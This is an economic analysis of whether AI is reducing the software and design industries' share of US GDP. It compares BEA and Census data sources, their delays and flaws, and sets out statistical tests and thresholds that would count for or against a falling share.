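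The amount of code written is a poor measure of output because code is an input to the product. Clients pay for a booking system that works, and a good programmer may improve it by deleting half the code. AI also makes it easy to write long programs, experiments that are later abandoned and several versions of the same feature, all of which add to the total.

Counting releases comes closer to measuring what clients want, but a release can be a new accounting program or a corrected spelling mistake. A download at least means somebody wanted the software, but many downloads are free, and new programs may take time to find users. Custom software is the hardest to count this way, because a program worth millions of dollars, such as a hospital's scheduling system, may have one client and no public downloads.

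The implied price depends heavily on which output we count. Suppose a software company's revenue rises 6 percent, its coding activity and releases grow as much as in that study, and its downloads stay the same.

| Count used as the volume of output | Change in count | Implied change in price |
|---|---|---|
| Coding activity | +180% | −62% |
| Releases | +30% | −18% |
| Downloads | None | +6% |

The company's software has become much cheaper, somewhat cheaper or slightly more expensive, depending on what statisticians count. To find out which, they would need to know what clients paid in both years for programs that do the same job.

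## Which measures together would show a falling share?

Price data are too sparse to show whether AI is shrinking the sector. But a real fall in its share of output should also appear in value added, firms' sales, freelancers' tax returns and clients' purchases. Under other explanations, these measures would change in different combinations.

### Four explanations for the same headlines

If IT firms keep cutting jobs while their clients' AI bills keep rising, AI may be reducing total spending on software and design relative to GDP. But clients may also be spending as much as before while AI does work that people used to do. Or they may be spending less at older firms and more at AI vendors in the same sector. The statistics may also have changed, for example because BEA moved a large company to another industry.

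| Measure | AI lowers the share | Work is displaced but spending holds | Value moves to AI vendors in the sector | The change comes from measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value added | Grows more slowly than GDP across the sector | Keeps pace with GDP | Falls behind at older firms; AI vendors make up the difference | Jumps when BEA revises or reclassifies |
| Sales | Grow more slowly than GDP | Keep pace with GDP | Fall behind at older firms, rise at AI vendors | Disagree with value added or with another survey |
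| Price of a finished job | Usually falls, without enough extra orders | Falls with enough extra orders, or holds while costs fall | Falls or holds at older firms | No particular change |
| Payroll jobs | Usually fall | Often fall | Fall at older firms, rise at AI vendors | Little change |
| Freelance income | Falls | Falls for simple work, may rise for complex work | Falls | Changes when new tax data arrive |
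| AI purchases by client industries | Rise most where spending on outside software and design falls most | Rise without a cut in that spending | Rise by about as much as payments to older firms fall | Appear under cloud services or other software |
| Imports of software and design work | Probably fall too | Hold steady | Probably fall | Change when a company books its sales in another country |

Payroll jobs are the weakest test because any of the first three explanations could explain a decline. Value added for the whole sector better distinguishes a falling share from a shift to AI vendors. If computer systems design loses $30 billion in value added and AI vendors in software publishing gain $30 billion, the sector's total stays the same.

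Clients' purchases help to identify why the share is falling. In a recession, clients would cut spending on outside developers whether or not they used AI. If AI is the cause, the cuts should be largest among the clients that use it most. Import data help to distinguish AI from offshoring, because AI should reduce purchases of programming from both India and Ohio, while offshoring should increase India's share of those purchases.

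### What each data source covers

No single source covers every row of the table, and the faster sources generally leave out more.

| Source | Coverage | Delay | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP by industry | Value added in every industry, but no separate line for design | About three months after the quarter | Early estimates use incomplete data |
| Quarterly Services Survey | Sales of businesses with employees, including design studios | About ten weeks | Sales include the cost of purchased inputs |
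| Annual Integrated Economic Survey | Annual sales and costs of businesses with employees | The 2023 data reached GDP 33 months after the year ended | Hard to compare with the surveys it replaced |
| Nonemployer statistics | Number and receipts of businesses without employees | More than two years | Receipts overstate value added |
| Tax records of freelance income | Receipts, costs and profits of sole proprietors and partnerships | The 2023 data reached GDP 33 months after the year ended | Owners choose their own industry code |
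| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Whether employers in each industry use AI | A few weeks | Measures use, not spending |
| Private payments data | Which suppliers a payment company's customers pay | A few weeks | The customers may not resemble other businesses |

The first two sources are less independent than they look. BEA normally checks its quarterly estimates against annual surveys and tax returns. But for its September 2025 update, sufficiently detailed results from the new annual survey weren't available in time, and it couldn't buy the tax data (BEA, 2025). The figures showing a flat share in 2023 and 2024 therefore probably relied heavily on quarterly surveys. If quarterly sales and value added agree for those years, that may only be because BEA calculated one from the other.

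The September 2026 update was the first that could use the Annual Integrated Economic Survey, which replaced seven older surveys. BEA planned to use the 2023 results on a "best-change" basis, applying the growth rate from the new source to its existing estimate. This is difficult in a survey's first year because the previous year's figure comes from a different survey. Suppose the old survey put an industry's sales at $500 billion in 2022 and the new one put them at $530 billion in 2023. The 6 percent increase could be real growth, or the new survey could include more firms. Where such differences between the surveys made the new data unusable, BEA planned to use other sources, mainly more frequent surveys.

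The change of surveys also interrupted one of the few long series on design. The Census Bureau's *Expenses for Specialized Design Services, All Establishments, Employer Firms* (2024) shows studios' costs rising from $12.0 billion in 2013 to $21.0 billion in 2022. The series ends that year, so it covers little of the period after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

Data on freelance income are also out of date because the tax data in the national figures stop at 2023. BEA lists 2024 tax data for unincorporated businesses among the sources for its state figures, so partial data for that year may be available sooner. But the tax data won't show whether a designer lost clients to AI, an agency or a cheaper designer abroad.

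Data on services imports are available sooner. BEA published the September 2026 totals on 4 November. But its surveys of services trade focus on businesses with large foreign transactions, so they can easily miss a restaurant that pays an illustrator in Manila.

### Design studios are selling more

The annual GDP by industry data don't list design separately, but the Quarterly Services Survey does. The Census Bureau's *Total Revenue for 5414* (2026) puts specialized design sales at $12.9 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025, up 24 percent from $10.4 billion a year earlier. Sales for all of 2025 were $44.3 billion. Evidence from the freelance platforms would lead us to expect a decline instead.

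Part of the explanation may be that design studios do many kinds of work. Interior designers, for example, often sell furniture along with their advice, and image generators can't supply furniture. Sales to businesses rose 13 percent, from $6.6 billion to $7.4 billion, more slowly than total sales, according to the Census Bureau's *Revenue from Businesses for 5414* (2026). Subtracting business sales from the total implies that sales to households and other clients rose about 43 percent. The total and business figures come from releases two months apart, so revisions could account for some of that difference.

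The increase is also suspiciously large. Design sales jumped 17 percent between the third and fourth quarters of 2025. In 2012, they rose only 1 percent between the same two quarters, according to the Census Bureau's *Total Revenue for 5414* (2025). From late 2012 to late 2024, they grew about 7 percent a year on average. A few large projects or a change in the businesses surveyed could have caused the jump, so it is not good evidence that design is booming. Still, these figures don't suggest that American studios' total sales are collapsing. The survey leaves out freelancers without employees, who could be losing work at the same time.

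### Two surveys of the same industry disagree

The Quarterly Services Survey shows computer systems design sales of $191.2 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025, up about 6 percent from a year earlier. The Census Bureau's *Quarterly Financial Report* (2026), compiled from companies' financial statements, shows sales in the same industry rising 22 percent, from $104.2 billion to $127.5 billion.

The difference between the two surveys' sales figures fell from $76.4 billion to $63.8 billion, or 17 percent. The financial report leaves out small companies, but the surveys don't measure the same activity, so the difference doesn't equal those companies' sales. The drop is therefore not strong evidence that small development shops were losing work.

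The subtraction isn't valid because the financial report assigns a whole company to one industry, including parts of the business that do something else. If a large company changes its main activity or buys a competitor from another industry, the report's sales figure for computer systems design can jump even if clients bought the same things as before. To test whether small shops are shrinking, the Census Bureau would have to compare firms of different sizes within the same survey.

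Sales can also grow faster than value added. In the second quarter of 2026, real gross output in private service industries grew at an annual rate of 6.0 percent, while their real value added grew at 2.5 percent, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Their purchases from other businesses must therefore have grown faster than their output. AI services may account for some of those purchases, but these totals don't show how much.

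### How large would a fall have to be?

If computer systems design's value added fell 10 percent relative to GDP, its share would drop from 1.78 to 1.60 percent. BEA's table of *Value added by Industry as a Percentage of Gross Domestic Product* rounds to one decimal place, so the printed share would drop from 1.8 to 1.6 percent.

Smaller changes are hard to read from the printed table because it rounds shares to one decimal place. A printed drop from 1.8 to 1.7 percent could be a fall from 1.751 to 1.749, which is almost no change, or from 1.849 to 1.651, which is a loss of about a tenth of the industry's share. Calculating the share from the dollar figures avoids this problem.

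Ordinary year-to-year variation is harder to avoid. Between 2010 and 2019, the industry's share rose by about 0.045 points a year on average, but individual years ranged from a fall of 0.04 points in 2013 to a rise of 0.11 in 2012. The standard deviation of these yearly changes, a measure of how far a typical year was from the average, was about 0.05 points. If each year's deviation were independent of the last, the standard deviation over two years would be about 0.07 points (0.05 × √2). A two-year change would then have to differ from the expected change by about 0.14 points, or two standard deviations, to stand out clearly.

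The next table shows how long that could take from the 2024 share of 1.78 percent if GDP grows 5 percent a year in current prices.

| Yearly growth in the industry's value added | Share after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.78% | 1.78% | 1.78% |
| 3% | 1.75% | 1.71% | 1.68% |
| 0% | 1.70% | 1.61% | 1.54% |
| −5% | 1.61% | 1.46% | 1.32% |

If AI reduced the industry's growth from 5 to 3 percent a year, the share would fall by only 0.10 points in three years. That could easily be ordinary variation. If growth stopped, the fall would stand out after two years.

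Revisions to GDP affect the share much less than revisions to the industry's value added. In September 2026, BEA raised its estimate of second-quarter real GDP growth by 0.7 percentage points at an annual rate. That raised the estimate of the quarter's GDP by less than 0.2 percent, which would lower a 1.78 percent share by about 0.003 percentage points. A 1 percent revision to the industry's value added would change the share by 0.018 points.

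Upwork's closure would change the share by even less than that. BEA (2026) reports a current-account deficit of $246.0 billion for the second quarter of 2026, equal to 3.0 percent of that quarter's GDP, which implies annual GDP of about $33 trillion. Clients spent $3.9 billion through Upwork in the year to September 2026, or about 0.012 percent of annual GDP. Even if every dollar had gone to American programmers and Upwork then closed, computer systems design's share would fall by only about 0.012 percentage points. Lowering the share by a tenth of a percentage point would take a loss more than eight times as large.

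If design lost a tenth of its payroll, the sector's share would fall by only about 0.007 points. The effect is just as hard to see in employment data. Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian told Moretti that it won't be visible across the whole workforce for years because "it's too diluted".

### Comparing software with another industry

If the share falls noticeably, one way to find out whether AI caused it is to compare computer systems design with a similar industry in which AI can do less of the work. Architecture and engineering firms also sell skilled work to businesses and lose sales when clients postpone projects. The table compares quarterly sales growth in the two industries, with architecture and engineering figures from the Census Bureau's *Total Revenue for 5413* (2026).

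| Quarter | Computer systems design | Architecture and engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.7% | 1.3% |

Sales in computer systems design and in architecture and engineering both nearly stopped growing at the end of 2025. The shared slowdown may reflect clients delaying all kinds of projects rather than an effect of coding agents. Software firms recovered more slowly in early 2026, but over the three quarters together their sales grew 2.6 percent, compared with 2.2 percent for architecture and engineering.

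Researchers should use several comparison industries and check whether the answer depends on which ones they choose, because any single one could bias the result. Architects and engineers, for example, also use AI, which would make the effect on software look smaller than it is. A boom in data centre construction could make it look larger by bringing engineers extra work.

Comparing different kinds of work within computer systems design would also help. Custom programming and the day-to-day running of clients' computer centres have separate NAICS codes, and AI agents can more easily take over much of the programming. If custom programming shrank while computer-centre work kept growing, high interest rates would be a less convincing explanation, although they could still hurt new projects more than routine work.

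### Comparing clients

A stronger test compares the clients themselves. Let H be spending on outside software and design per $100 of sales in industries that buy a lot of AI, and L the same for industries that buy little. The difference-in-differences estimate is:

effect = (H after − H before) − (L after − L before)

Suppose H falls from $3.00 in 2022 to $2.40 in 2026, while L falls from $2.00 to $1.90. H falls by $0.60 and L by $0.10, so the estimated effect is a fall of $0.50 per $100 of sales. Now suppose that H had already fallen by $0.10 between 2018 and 2022, while L stayed the same. If that trend would have continued anyway, only $0.40 of the $0.50 can be due to AI.

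If the industries that buy a lot of AI have sales of $10 trillion, $0.40 per $100 of sales comes to $40 billion, or 0.12 percent of GDP. Some of that money would have gone to developers abroad, so American firms would lose less. The estimate also leaves out any loss that is equally large in both groups of clients.

The data for this comparison are incomplete. Highfill and Samuels' measure of AI use draws on the Annual Business Survey for 2019, 2022 and 2023 and the Business Trends and Outlook Survey for 2023, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). Those surveys can rank industries by use, but they count both a bank that tries one chatbot and a bank that replaces half its contractors as users. BEA's input-output tables show what each industry buys, but between benchmark years they partly rely on earlier buying patterns. A sudden switch from contractors to AI could therefore not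 appear in the tables until the next benchmark.

Payment records could fill part of this gap if companies such as Ramp tracked what each client paid to agencies, IT firms, freelancers and AI vendors. The records would have to include clients that started buying software or design after 2022, so that ordinary client turnover doesn't look like displacement. The analysis would also have to compare clients of similar size and growth, because a fast-growing company may buy more AI and more custom software at the same time, which can hide the substitution.

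### Comparing countries

Generative AI reached most rich countries at about the same time, but changes in tax rules and interest rates varied by country. In 2022, for example, the United States restricted the tax deduction for software development. If IT firms in countries without that change lost about as much work as American firms, the tax rule would be a poor explanation for the American losses.

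Researchers could repeat the client comparison in Britain. In the two British surveys that Coyle and Poquiz compare, 27 to 29 percent of firms in finance, property and business services were using or testing AI, compared with 11 to 12 percent in construction. If AI is causing clients to spend less on outside software and design, firms in finance, property and business services should have cut that spending by more than construction firms. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, and the percentages aren't adjusted to represent all firms, so they are better for ranking industries than for measuring how much AI each one uses.

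Data from countries that export programming can also help distinguish offshoring from AI displacement. If American firms are moving work to India, Indian IT firms' sales to the United States should rise as American IT firms lose business. If AI is replacing the work, IT firms' sales should weaken in both countries. Offshoring and displacement can happen at once, in which case the comparison would show only which effect is larger.

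### Earlier trends and later revisions

The wrong baseline can easily produce a false result. Computer systems design's share rose from 1.35 percent in 2010 to 1.55 percent in 2012, or 0.10 points a year. At that pace it would have reached 1.75 percent in 2014, but it was 1.52 percent. A researcher using this method who assumed that a new technology arrived at the end of 2012 would have attributed the 0.23-point shortfall to it, even though there was no generative AI to cause it.

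Researchers should repeat their calculations with false starting dates before 2022. If the method often finds large effects where none could exist, they should have little confidence in its estimate for 2022. The Quarterly Services Survey suits this test because its figures for computer systems design go back to late 2003 and those for specialized design to 2012. Researchers can also test the method by comparing AI-heavy and AI-light clients before 2022.

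Researchers also need to wait for better data. BEA typically revises the past five years of data each autumn (BEA 2026). If the 33-month delay continues, tax data for 2025 will reach the national figures in September 2028 and data for 2026 a year later. BEA also makes a larger, comprehensive update about every five years. The last was in 2023, so the next should come around 2028. Researchers should take the starting and ending shares from the same release so that they don't mistake a revision for a change in the economy.

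### A test for and against

The test below requires computer systems design's share to fall at least 0.15 percentage points from its 2024 level. The largest fall since 1997 was about 0.11 points, after the dot-com boom, so an ordinary downturn would probably not be enough. If GDP grows 5 percent a year, the share would fall that much within two years only if the industry's value added hardly grew. The share must also stay low for two years, because one bad year could be a pause in clients' spending.

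| Measure | Counts for AI lowering the share | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Computer systems design's share of GDP | 1.63% or less for two years in a row | 1.73% or more for three years in a row, while clients' AI spending at least doubles |
| Combined share of computer systems design and publishing, 3.3% in 2024 | Also falls by at least 0.15 points | Holds steady or rises, which suggests a shift to AI vendors |
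| Spending by client industries | Falls more among heavy AI buyers, by enough to explain at least half the loss, with no similar gap before 2022 | Falls equally among heavy and light AI buyers, or the gap already existed before 2022 |
| Imports of programming work | Fall, or rise by less than half the loss | Rise by at least half the loss, which suggests offshoring |

At GDP of $33 trillion, a loss of 0.15 percentage points is about $50 billion a year. The client comparison would therefore have to attribute to AI at least $25 billion of lost American sales, net of purchased inputs. If publishing and computer systems design lose share but data processing gains as much, researchers should check whether BEA has placed the AI vendors in data processing before counting the result as a loss for software.

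A share between 1.63 and 1.73 percent would not settle the question. Neither would a steady share combined with large cuts by heavy AI buyers, because AI could be slowing an industry that would otherwise have grown faster than GDP. In that case, the client comparison is better evidence about AI than the share is.

Design needs a separate test because the sector is too small for its decline to be visible in GDP. Businesses paid American design studios $25.9 billion in 2025. If those payments fell by more than 10 percent, to below $23.3 billion, and stayed there for two years while architecture and engineering kept growing, that would be evidence of a falling share for design. Nonemployer businesses' receipts would also have to fall, because otherwise the work may have moved from studios to freelancers. If studios' sales to businesses and freelancers' receipts both grew at least as fast as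 GDP for three years, that would be evidence against a falling share. As with software, a decline should be attributed to AI only if the clients that use AI most make the largest cuts in their design spending.

If the software share fell below the threshold in 2026 and 2027, BEA's annual update in September 2028 could provisionally show the drop. At the current delay, tax data for 2027 would not confirm it until September 2030.
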